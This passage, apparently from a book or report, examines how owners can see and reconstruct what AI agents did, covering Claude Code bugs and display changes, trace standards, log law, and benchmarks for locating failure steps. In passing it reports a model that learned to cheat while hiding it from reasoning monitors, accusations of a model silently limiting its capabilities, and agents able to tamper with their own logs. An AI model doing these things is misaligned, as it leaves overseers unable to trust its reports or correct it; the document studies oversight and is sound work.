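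Reports can also give engineers access to the right session. When a user in the thread said that Claude Code rushed its work even at high effort, Cherny asked for a report through the bug command so that his team could check whether this was a fault or "within variance". Another user posted several report numbers, but it is unknown whether any of them led to the bug. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the problems because people sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

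### The infrastructure bugs of 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode seven months earlier. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The bugs were in the systems that run the models, so even a complete record of the harness would not have revealed them.

One bug sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic, it affected 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same place, so a few users had repeated trouble while others had none.

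Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The remaining bug was in the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips, and it could make the system skip the most probable next token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behavior could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 hid this bug until Anthropic removed the workaround in August.

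Users who saw stray Thai characters could report a specific fault, but those whose requests went to the wrong servers just got worse answers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if the user had not submitted them as feedback. These rules protect customers, but they may also keep the company from examining a failure until someone reports it.

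After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on the systems customers use. Those measures were a sensible response to faulty servers, but a quality check would miss a harness bug that appears only after an idle hour unless somebody designed the check to wait that long. In 2026, the company promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of evaluations on every system prompt change, and to gradually release changes that might affect quality. Gradual release is the most useful of these for finding unknown faults, because the company can compare users who have the change with users who do not.

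### The dispute over the delay

Many users were angry about how long Anthropic took to explain the decline. Nolan reports that some felt "gaslit", and that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. Dave Kennedy, who runs the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec, said he was glad Anthropic was addressing the problems but that taking a month was "crummy". Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open. It told Fortune that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had fully documented, and that the fixes were available. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April.

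The dates support part of the criticism. Anthropic fixed the caching bug on 10 April and explained it publicly 13 days later. In between, when Axios asked about the complaints, the company pointed to a 6 March post about how to change the effort level, which was correct advice about a different problem. Anthropic may have wanted to finish its investigation first, and it did not find the harm from the length limit until around 20 April. Even so, it could have told users on 10 April that sessions resumed after an idle hour had been unreliable, so that they could check the work from those sessions.

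Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had deliberately made Claude worse to save it. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied that it intentionally degrades its models. The suspicion had some basis, since both the lower effort setting and the caching change were meant to reduce the time or tokens each request took. Still, a wish to save tokens would not explain a bug that apparently used more of them. The public record does not show how much the shortage of computing power influenced the original decisions.

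Users kept complaining after the postmortem. InfoQ reports that after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit, a Reddit user found that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief. The user wrote a script to counteract them and said the results improved. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression of better results is weak evidence, for the statistical reasons given earlier. Other users said that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. One commenter warned that in automated work, the loss of quality might go unnoticed until three tasks later.

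Users complained about secretly weakened models before this episode. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, which OpenAI denied. The two Anthropic postmortems show that such complaints can have a real cause even when the model is unchanged, but they don't settle what happened with GPT-4. In June 2026, a Fortune headline reported accusations of "secret sabotage" because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers. A deliberate limit like this would leave engineers no bug to find, and users would depend on the company to disclose it.

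## What users are shown and what records they can obtain

On 27 January 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.20 of Claude Code, its coding agent. Earlier versions had shown users the name of each file the agent read, but this one displayed lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern" instead. The entry for that version in Anthropic's *Changelog* does not mention that the file names were removed, only that these lines now change from "Reading" to "Read" when a step is finished.

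Programmers objected on GitHub, a critical blog post reached Hacker News in February, and The Register reported on the dispute. The session file on each user's computer still recorded every tool call, but users could no longer see the names in time to stop the agent.

### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

The main complaint was that a count of files doesn't show whether the agent is on the right track. One commenter, a chief technology officer who wanted to check the names in the first three seconds and then turn to other work, said that files with "payment" in their names can belong to different parts of a business, and that the model looks in the wrong part at least once a day. Another said that seeing the names had often let him interrupt and add context, which saved thousands of tokens. Developers also raised security, because a user who saw only "Read 3 files" instead of the file names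 would not know that an agent asked to fix a web page was opening a list of passwords.

File names can also help people who don't program. If the shop owner from the earlier example asks the agent to update the opening hours on her website and sees it open a folder called "old-site-2019", she can tell that something is wrong.

Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong when the product first came out, whereas Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days. Users had complained about the amount of output, and some terminal programs were slow to display it. Anthropic's staff had tried the condensed display for over a month, and he said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. Several programmers rejected the point about slow terminals. But one commenter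 wanted to hide all the code and see only summaries, plans, decisions and questions, so Cherny was right that users differ.

Cherny also admitted that the change had "missed the mark" for some users. Anthropic changed verbose mode, which had shown nearly everything, to show file names without the model's reasoning. Users could press Ctrl+O to see the reasoning and other details. This confused people who remembered the old verbose mode, and Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. One developer had scripts that used the old verbose output as a log and would now have to rebuild that log. On 17 February, version 2.1.45 added the name of the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line, but only while the agent was working on it.

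"Details on demand" does not suit everyone. Sighted users can skim a long display, but a screen reader reads out each line in turn. A blind programmer who runs technology at an accessibility company objected that the change left a choice between no information and all of it, removing the useful middle setting that showed only file names. Cherny recommended the new verbose mode, which was meant to restore that setting.

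The critics had the better argument about file names, which take up little space and let a user correct the agent. Cherny's argument is stronger for long runs, because users are unlikely to read 2,000 file names from a night's work and a good summary of unusual actions would be more useful. A display could show names at the start of a task, when a correction saves the most work, and condense them later.

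Claude Code hid file names from users and later the model's ongoing reasoning as well. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from workshops in London, where developers pointed out the missing reasoning in recent versions. Some felt that they were being pushed out of the programming process.

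### What owners can get from five agents

Programmers who use Claude Code can still inspect more than most owners of personal agents can. The table compares Claude Code with OpenClaw and with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on websites. The description of ChatGPT agent's display comes from AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside account of the product as it was at the end of 2025.

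| | OpenClaw | Claude Code | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live display | Replies, plus tool details in verbose mode | Grouped steps, plus file names in verbose mode | A view of reasoning and actions, or of the agent's virtual desktop |
| Stored trace | Local database | Local session file | Action trace in the chat, held by OpenAI |
| Reasoning text | Depends on the connected model | Hidden by default, a summary at most | Visible, probably as a summary |
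| Settings and version | Commands for status and context | Version command, effort level on screen | Model name, no harness version found |
| Export | Copy of the local files | Export command, or copy of the session file | Chat export, unclear whether it includes every action |
| Kept for | Under the owner's control | 30 days by default, adjustable | Normally until the user deletes the chat |

Instinct and Muse are missing from the table because neither company appears to have published what records a run creates, how long it keeps them or how a customer can get a copy. Both may well keep detailed traces for their own engineers. But Annica Benning learned from a confirmation email that her agent had bought a bikini. A customer who has only the chat and such emails can tell what the agent bought but not which step skipped the approval.

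OpenClaw and Claude Code store their records locally, so users can read or copy them without asking anyone. These records can still be incomplete. In March, Anthropic fixed a bug that caused some tasks to lose their transcript when the user moved them to the background. A user who finds a gap in a transcript can't assume that the agent did nothing at that point.

Claude Code has a separate debug log for technical faults. Since January this log has included failed and refused tool calls, but by March Claude Code no longer wrote it by default. Users can turn it on during a session with the /debug command, which helps with faults they can reproduce but not with faults that occurred before they turned it on.

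The session file is an ordinary file on the owner's computer, so an agent with permission to run commands there could also edit or delete it, deliberately or by accident. In July, Anthropic added a rule to auto mode that blocks tampering with these files, according to the release notes for Claude Code v2.1.205. Copying the session file to a place the agent cannot reach would be even safer.

How long a record lasts matters most for silent failures. Suppose an agent cancels an insurance policy by mistake on 1 March and the owner finds out on 10 April, when the insurer refuses a claim. With its default settings, Claude Code would already have deleted the transcript of a session that ended on 1 March. Users can extend the retention period in the settings, but this only helps if they do it before the transcript is deleted.

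### What developers of thirty agents disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including chat products, browser agents and business platforms. The information ranged from the underlying model to how a user can stop a run. They found detailed action traces with visible reasoning in 10 of the 30 agents, and summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces in another 6. For many business agents, it was unclear from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

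The researchers also report that 12 agents either offered no usage monitoring or only notified customers when they reached a limit. Usage monitoring covers such things as how much of an allowance someone has used, so an agent could lack it and still show every step it took.

The Index classes ChatGPT agent's reasoning as visible, but OpenAI withholds raw reasoning tokens from developers, so users probably see a summary. A user of such an agent may see all of its actions but only some of its reasoning. The Index's categories don't distinguish between full and partial reasoning.

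The researchers could more easily document how to stop an agent than how to reconstruct what it had done. They found a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents that could run on their own had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. Two of the five browser agents gave users little chance to intervene after a task had started, so even a perfect live display would serve mainly as a record.

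Developers published the least about safety. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, testing and social impact. They left 66 percent of entries blank for business agents, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat products. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes such disclosure as "dangerously lagging". Shane Mac might have learned from a published safety test how often an agent shares information with the wrong people, though not why his bank balances appeared in Slack.

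The figures describe what companies publish, not everything their products do. The researchers read documents and tried out some interfaces but did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four responded in substance. The paper also inconsistently counts the agents with their own safety documents, giving four in one place and two in another. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* gives the cut-off date as 31 December 2025. Within two months, Claude Code had condensed its display and hidden its reasoning by default, so an accurate entry can go out of date quickly.

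Staufer and colleagues identify a further difficulty, which is that different companies may supply an agent's model, harness and tools. No single company can solve this by publishing more. OpenClaw's owner, for example, chooses the model's provider. The owner can see that OpenClaw sent a request, and the provider can see how its servers handled it, but neither has the complete record.

### Why providers withhold raw reasoning

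In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model and explained why it would hide the model's reasoning from users. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs such as an attempt to manipulate the user. For this to work, the company should not train the reasoning to follow its rules on acceptable content. But without that training, the reasoning could contain text that OpenAI did not want customers to see. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

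The competitive concern is that another company could use the reasoning to train its own model, a practice known as distillation. Reasoning text includes many intermediate steps that the final answer leaves out, so it makes better training material. Anthropic says it returns summaries to prevent misuse. When it first released a model with visible reasoning, in February 2025, it warned that the text could contain wrong or half-formed ideas and that people might use it to find ways around the model's safeguards.

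The monitoring argument has some experimental support. OpenAI researchers found that a model they penalised for suspicious reasoning could learn to cheat without writing about it. If customers read every line, a company would have a commercial reason to train the model to make its reasoning look polite and sensible, which might also teach it to hide cheating. This is a good argument against training the text for appearance, but it does not show that an owner must never see the reasoning from a run that deleted their data.

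A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning in such a case. In the dentist example, the owner needs to see the sentence "Cancel first", but a summary might read "The agent worked out how to reschedule the appointment." The summary is written before anyone has complained, so nothing marks the cancellation as important.

Providers could release the raw text of an agent's reasoning for a failed run when a user reports it. With Claude, an encrypted copy of that reasoning may already be on the user's computer. If providers limited requests, competitors would get little text to train on. But handling the requests would take staff time, and the reasoning might not show why the agent acted as it did.

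### What a complete trace contains

OpenTelemetry, an open project whose formats and free tools many companies use to monitor software, has a standard for recording this kind of information. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the parts of an agent's run, so one program can display traces from different agents. In 2025 the project still described these conventions as in development, so names and details can change.

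The basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a list of attributes. Each span can point to the larger operation it belongs to, so the spans form a tree. Three kinds of span matter most for an agent.

| Span | Main attributes | Content recorded only if someone turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run ("invoke_agent") | Agent's name, conversation identifier, any error | Instructions and messages |
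| Model call ("chat") | Provider, model requested, model that answered, number of tokens, reason the model stopped | Prompt and reply |
| Tool call ("execute_tool") | Tool's name, call identifier, any error | Arguments and result |

The dentist request would produce one agent span with seven spans inside it. Four would record the model calls that led to the search for the appointment, the cancellation, the search for free mornings and the final reply. The other three would record the tools that the harness ran. Each span has its own times, so a reader could see that the cancellation came before the search for a new slot.

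By default, the trace would contain none of the text. The conventions advise against recording messages unless someone chooses to, because messages can be large and may hold sensitive information. A tool's name and position in the trace can be enough to reveal a wrong order of steps, at least to a reader who remembers the request. They would not explain why Matt Smith received 72 eggs, because the quantity is in the arguments of a tool call. They also would not show that Mac's agent chose the wrong Slack channel. In both cases, the trace would show a successful tool call.

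A trace that records both the model requested and the model that answered can also be useful. Some Claude Code users complained that the agent handed tasks to the cheaper model Haiku, and such a trace would let them count how often this happened. It would not prove that Haiku caused a particular error.

A trace with all the optional content would be much closer to a complete record, but what it captures still depends on where the software records it. A trace would have revealed the Claude Code caching bug only if it included the harness's instruction to discard reasoning or the text that finally reached the model. A trace of Summer Yue's session would need to include the compaction summary.

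Claude Code can send its records to OpenTelemetry tools. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added the customer's subscription plan and the model's provider to these records. They leave out the text of the user's prompts unless someone changes a setting. Companies use these records to follow many employees' agents at once, but collecting them requires a program that receives and stores the data, which few people would set up at home. Faults in the logging software can also leave gaps. Until February, when Claude Code ran unattended without an interactive screen, it failed to send the event that records whether a tool call was allowed.

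### The privacy cost of recording everything

A personal agent's full trace can be more revealing than any single account the agent uses, because it may combine the owner's email with bank balances, medical appointments and travel plans. It also contains information about people who never agreed to use the agent. A complete trace of Shalini Dinesh's party planning, for example, would have included the allergies of other people's children.

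Passwords and login codes are especially dangerous to record. If Instinct recorded everything it read while fetching a login code from a user's email, the trace would contain the code. A code usually expires within minutes, but an access key for a cloud service can work for years. In January, Anthropic fixed a security flaw that could expose passwords and access keys in Claude Code's debug logs. Anyone who posts a log containing them online to get help could give strangers access to their accounts.

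Full recording also creates many copies. Each prompt contains the whole conversation so far, so a trace that stores every prompt repeats everything that came before. If a run has n model calls and each adds k tokens to the conversation, the stored prompts add up to:

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1)/2

If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the stored prompts total 2.55 million. An email that the agent opened at the start would appear 50 times. Someone who later wanted it deleted would have to rely on the company to find every copy. Storing the text once and referring to it from each span avoids most of this duplication, and OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for that.

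Since 30 October, organisations that route Claude Code through their own gateway can log which safety filter stopped a request without storing the text that triggered it. An administrator can then see that, for example, a personal data filter stopped the request. This doesn't help much if the filter was wrong, because the administrator can't see the text it matched.

Keeping records on the customer's own machine is another compromise. In November, Anthropic stopped uploading debug logs at the end of sessions that companies run on their own servers. The log of a failed session now stays on the customer's server unless the customer has chosen to remove it. Anthropic sees less private data, but its engineers can't examine the failure until the customer sends them the log.

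Most people could reasonably keep the full content of an agent's runs locally for a limited time and a sparse list of its actions for longer. If something went wrong, the owner could preserve the relevant run and remove other people's details before sharing it. The product would need to offer both kinds of record, explain them clearly, and make them easy to find.

### When the law requires logs

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on the subject, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and let the provider and the organisation using the system monitor it. For most of these systems, the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so it doesn't necessarily require full messages or reasoning text.

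Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to keep the automatically generated logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Claude Code, by comparison, keeps transcripts for 30 days by default.

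Most personal assistants fall outside these rules because booking a table or sorting email is not a high-risk purpose. Under the Act, the high-risk class mainly covers safety components of regulated products and listed uses in areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and migration. A person who uses an agent for private, non-professional purposes is also not a deployer under the Act. Using an agent for Yue's inbox, Benning's shopping or Dinesh's party would almost certainly not count as high-risk, regardless of how much damage resulted.

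The same OpenClaw agent could fall under the rules if the shop owner used it to rank job applicants and reject the weakest. Employment is on the list, so she could have a deployer's duties. She might also take on a provider's duties, because Article 25 can apply to someone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Few shop owners would expect a new instruction in a chat to have this effect.

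None of these duties applied yet in November 2026. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products, but an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once the duties apply, Articles 12, 19 and 26 will require organisations to create and keep logs, mainly for their own monitoring and for the authorities. These articles do not give ordinary users the right to read the logs.

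### Whether users can demand a copy

Data protection law is more promising for an individual because it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it processes about them. A record of errands that an agent ran for a named customer would generally contain such data. The organisation normally has one month to reply and can take two more for complex requests.

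The EU's Court of Justice has applied the right of access to logs. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data and why. The court held that the right covered the dates and purposes of those consultations, but generally not the names of the employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. In another judgment that year, on the credit agency CRIF, the court said that a copy must reproduce the person's data faithfully and intelligibly, and can include extracts from documents or databases where the person needs them to exercise their rights.

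By the same logic, a European customer of Instinct or Muse should be able to get at least the parts of a trace that concern them, such as messages, purchases and the times of tool calls. The right covers only the personal data in the log, so a company could leave out technical settings unrelated to the customer. It could also remove information about other people, and it might argue that some parts would reveal trade secrets, though that argument does not justify refusing everything.

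Whether users can obtain an AI model's reasoning text is less clear, and the court does not appear to have decided the question. A sentence such as "The user prefers mornings and dislikes phone calls" is about an identifiable person, and the court has taken a broad view of personal data that includes opinions and assessments. But a company might say that raw reasoning reveals how its model works, or that it has not kept the text.

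Users who obtain their data may still not get an explanation. The regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the court said that providing a complicated formula would not be enough. But this right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit, so it is unlikely to cover an unwanted grocery order.

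Someone who runs OpenClaw at home would probably get nothing by asking the project's developers for the trace, because it is on the owner's own machine. The model's provider may hold copies of what the agent sent, and the owner could ask for those. Other people whose emails the agent read could also ask the provider, but the regulation would not normally apply to an owner who used the agent for purely personal purposes.

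Benning lives in San Francisco, so she would have to rely on California law instead. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents request the specific personal information that larger businesses have collected about them. She could ask Instinct for the messages, tool calls and approval record for the bikini order. The company would normally have 45 days to answer and could extend this by another 45, by which time the shop might no longer accept a return.

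## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Suppose an agent's owner has the complete trace of a failed run. The trace may contain hundreds of entries, most of them harmless. She is looking for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In an invented example, a woman asks her agent to book flights and a hotel for a friend's wedding in Porto. The date is in an email, along with a code that gives guests a discount at the hotel.

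| Step | What the trace shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox for "Porto wedding". Result: nothing found |
| 2 | Search all mail folders. Result: the invitation, "Friday 05/03/2027", with a guest code for the hotel |
| 3 | Plan: "The wedding is on 3 May. Fly out on 2 May and back on 4 May." |
| 4 | Search for flights on Sunday 2 May and Tuesday 4 May. Result: several found |
| 5 | Buy the cheapest flights, non-refundable. Result: success |
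| 6 | Search for a room from 2 to 4 May. Result: available |
| 7 | Fill in the hotel's booking form. Result: success |
| 8 | Enter the guest code. Result: "Code not valid for these dates" |

The decisive error is at step 3, where the agent misreads the wedding date. The invitation puts the day first, as is usual in Portugal, so the wedding is on 5 March. By the time the error message appears at step 8, the agent has already bought flights for the wrong month. The owner might suspect from the message that the code has expired, but a working code would not help her. The search at step 1 also failed, but the agent recovered at step 2.

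Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let Z(t) be the outcome if step t is replaced with a correct action and the agent continues from there. In a failed run, the decisive error is the smallest t for which Z(t) = 0. In the Porto run, correcting step 1 still leads to failure (Z(1) = 1), but correcting step 3 leads to success (Z(3) = 0). The trace records only the original run, so anyone who names the decisive error has to judge how the run would have gone after the correction.

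### The benchmarks of 2025

This definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), in which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark. It consists of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and discussed the cases they were unsure about.

The researchers then tested whether language models could find the same steps. In one method, the model read the whole trace and named a step. In another, it went through the trace step by step and stopped at the first step it labeled as the error. They also tried halving, in which the model picks which half of the trace contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. Halving a 64-step trace takes only six decisions, but after one wrong decision the search can no longer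 find the error. If each decision is right 80 percent of the time, all six are right in only 26 percent of cases (0.8^6).

Reading the whole run at once worked best for identifying the agent at fault, while going through it step by step worked best for identifying the faulty step. The highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent but only 14.2 percent for the step.

TRAIL, a benchmark that the testing company Patronus AI published the same year, sets a broader task. Human annotators located and classified 841 errors in 148 traces, almost six per trace, and a model has to find all of them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent on a measure that required it to correctly identify both the location and the type of each error.

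### How AgentRx looks for the step

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that gives the model evidence before it picks the step where a run went wrong. The system looks for the first failure from which the agent does not recover, which is close to the decisive error.

AgentRx first writes rules that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tool specifications and any written policy, and apply throughout the run. It adds others at each step, based on what has happened so far. In one example, an agent looks up a product and tells the customer that there are 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx writes a rule that this number must match the tool's response, recounts the options and records a violation. In the Porto run, a useful rule would be that the weekday of the planned wedding date must match the invitation. The invitation gives the day as Friday, but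 the planned date, 3 May 2027, is a Monday.

Ordinary code checks the rules about numbers and formats, while a language model checks those that depend on meaning. A model acting as judge then receives the trace, the list of violations and a checklist of questions about types of failure. It selects the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, and it can disregard violations that look irrelevant.

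The researchers tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs that people had labelled by hand. The labelling took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes per run. Each run has one label for the type of failure at the critical step. The shares below combine the paper's figures for its four groups of runs.

| Type of failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the output of a tool | 31% |
| It departed from its instructions or plan | 24% |
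| It lacked information that the user had not given | 12% |
| It invented, changed or left out information | 10% |
| It misunderstood the request and made a wrong plan | 8% |
| A safety rule or access restriction blocked it | 6% |
| A system or connection failed | 5% |
| No tool existed for what the user wanted | 4% |
| It made an invalid tool call | 1% |

Ordinary error logs most easily catch failed connections and invalid tool calls, which account for only about 5 percent of these runs. The Porto agent made the most common type of mistake when it misread a date that its search had returned correctly.

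The next table shows how often AgentRx identified the exact step the annotators chose. The plain judge uses the same model, GPT-5, and is given the trace and a description of the failure types, but no violations or checklist.

| Group of runs | Runs | Median steps | Plain judge | With violations and checklist | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
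| Cloud service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The paper's headline claim is an average improvement of 75 percent over prior work, which here means an adapted version of the Who&When procedure that found the right step in 18.8 percent of the shop runs. AgentRx gains at most ten percentage points over the plain judge if it uses the violations and the checklist throughout, and it gains nothing on the cloud incidents. The best setting also differs from group to group, and nobody would know in advance which one to choose for a new kind of agent. The high scores on cloud incidents are less impressive than they look, because a typical run there has only three steps to choose from.

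The plain judge's results suggest that much of the progress since 2025 came from better models. The judge found the right step in about a third of the web and file runs. These runs come from Who&When, but the researchers had relabelled them, so the comparison with 14.2 percent is only rough.

When AgentRx is wrong, it can be far off. On the web and file runs, its answer was on average 12 steps from the right one, compared with more than 22 for the plain judge. In one run, the coordinating agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF, but it hadn't. AgentRx instead traced the failure to a content filter that stopped the agent at step 51, after the run had already gone wrong.

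In a third of the shop runs, the agent failed because the user had not told it something it needed. These are the failures users could most easily prevent themselves, by saying more at the start. When given the checklist, AgentRx never classified one of them correctly, whether or not it also had the violations. This may be because a rule can compare a wrong value with the right one but has nothing to compare a missing value with.

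*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, an August 2026 overview by Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, concludes that even the best models are still only modestly accurate at finding the failure point. It describes a newer system for coding agents that hides irrelevant parts of the trace and retrieves details only when it needs them. AgentRx costs about 18 cents per run in its cheaper mode, far less than 22 minutes of an expert's time. It can suggest where to start reading, but on a long run it will probably name the wrong step.

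### Why the same request may not fail again

An engineer who doubts a diagnosis normally repeats the failure and watches what happens. This is harder with an agent because the model's choices are partly random. The agent may read the date correctly the next time it attempts the Porto booking, and a rare failure could take a hundred attempts to reappear.

The agent's surroundings also change as flights sell out and websites update their pages. The failed run itself left a confirmation for flights on 2 and 4 May in the owner's mailbox. If the agent finds that confirmation on the second attempt, it has new evidence that the wedding is in May.

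The model can give different answers even with a frozen copy of the mailbox and no random draws. Engineers can remove the random draws by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next token. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The probabilities therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model chooses.

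Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

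The researchers then rewrote the software so that it added the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. People who run an open model themselves can accept that delay to get repeatable results, but customers of a commercial model depend on what the provider offers.

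"Queens" and "New York City" are both correct, and many such differences will not affect what an agent does. But the longer the run, the more likely it is that one of them will. If the agent has a 5 percent chance of taking a different action at each step, an eight-step run will repeat the same actions 66 percent of the time, and a 50-step run only 8 percent of the time.

### Replaying a run from a checkpoint

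Engineers can rerun an agent from any step, instead of from the beginning, if the harness saves a checkpoint before each one. A checkpoint is a copy of everything the next step depends on, including the text in the context window, the memory files, the settings and the exact version of the model.

With a full set of records, an engineer can replay the run. The harness supplies the model's stored replies and the tools' stored results, so nothing depends on chance and the replay does not buy another ticket. This can expose faults in the harness, because its code runs again, but it does not test why the model chose 3 May, because the model does not run again.

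To test a cause, the engineer restarts the agent from a checkpoint and has the model generate the remaining steps again. Suppose she restarts the Porto run 20 times just before step 3 without changing anything, and the agent books the right dates eight times. She then restarts it 20 times with the correct date already in the plan, and it succeeds 19 times. These results would be strong evidence that the date matters. They would also show that the agent misreads this invitation more often than not, so the original failure was not a rare accident.

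The replay becomes harder after the correction, because the agent now searches for flights on the correct date, 4 March, and the recording contains no results for that search. The engineer needs a simulated airline site or the real site with payment switched off, though the real site will not show the prices and seats from the day of the original run.

Huo and colleagues report that current testing tools offer only limited support for controlling or replaying the random parts of a run. They also describe AgentDebug, a system that restarts an agent from the suspected step with an explanation of the error. Its results suggest that repairs work better when a system locates the error more precisely. Such a restart can save a task still under way, but the Porto agent would need to restart before it pays for the flights in step 5.

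### Whether one step can carry the blame

Replay can also show that a run has no single decisive error. Suppose the engineer restarts the Porto agent just before step 5 and makes it compare the weekdays before it pays. If the agent then notices the mistake and succeeds 18 times out of 20, either of two repairs would have saved the run. Step 3 still meets the definition because it comes earlier, but choosing the earliest step is a convention and does not show that the missing check at step 5 was less important.

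The definition is also hard to apply to things the agent did not do. After finding the invitation, the agent could have asked the owner which date "05/03" meant. Two annotators who both understand the run perfectly could still disagree about where it went wrong. One might think the ambiguous date called for a question and say the run went wrong when the agent didn't ask, before it wrote its plan. The other might think an invitation to a wedding in Portugal is clear enough and blame the plan.

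Researchers can disagree about which step made a run fail. One run appears in both the Who&When collection and the one by Barke and colleagues. The Who&When annotators marked an error that, according to Barke and colleagues, the agent recovered from by switching from a web browser to a file reader. Barke and colleagues marked a later step, where the agent invented a file path.

Three of their own annotators labelled the same 30 runs and agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers present this mainly as evidence that their types of failure are clear, but two people can agree that an agent misread a tool's output and still disagree about when the run could no longer succeed.

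The cause may also lie outside the steps. Wang and colleagues point out that Who&When attributes failures to particular steps of a run, whereas modern harnesses also make choices before the agent begins and determine afterwards whether it has finished. If the Porto agent had a stored note to read dates in the American order, it followed that note correctly at step 3. Correcting the step would fix this trip, but the agent would misread the next European date in the same way.

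The objection is largely right about causes, but it matters less for the practical use of these tools. Someone with a 36-step trace benefits from a tool that directs her to the right few steps, even if two of them could equally be called decisive. Disagreement among annotators limits how high a tool can score, but the annotators agreed well enough that their disagreement is unlikely to explain scores of around 40 percent on long runs.

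A better tool would show the whole chain of errors, not just one step. The AgentRx collection already stores such a chain for each run, and its 44 web and file runs contain 295 failures. Seeing the chain would let each person choose a repair they are able to make. The model's developer could improve how the model reads dates, and the maker of the harness could require a weekday check before every purchase. The owner can do neither, but she could tell the agent to buy only refundable tickets. That instruction would not correct any step in the trace, but it would have let her get her money back.

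### A run that looked like a success

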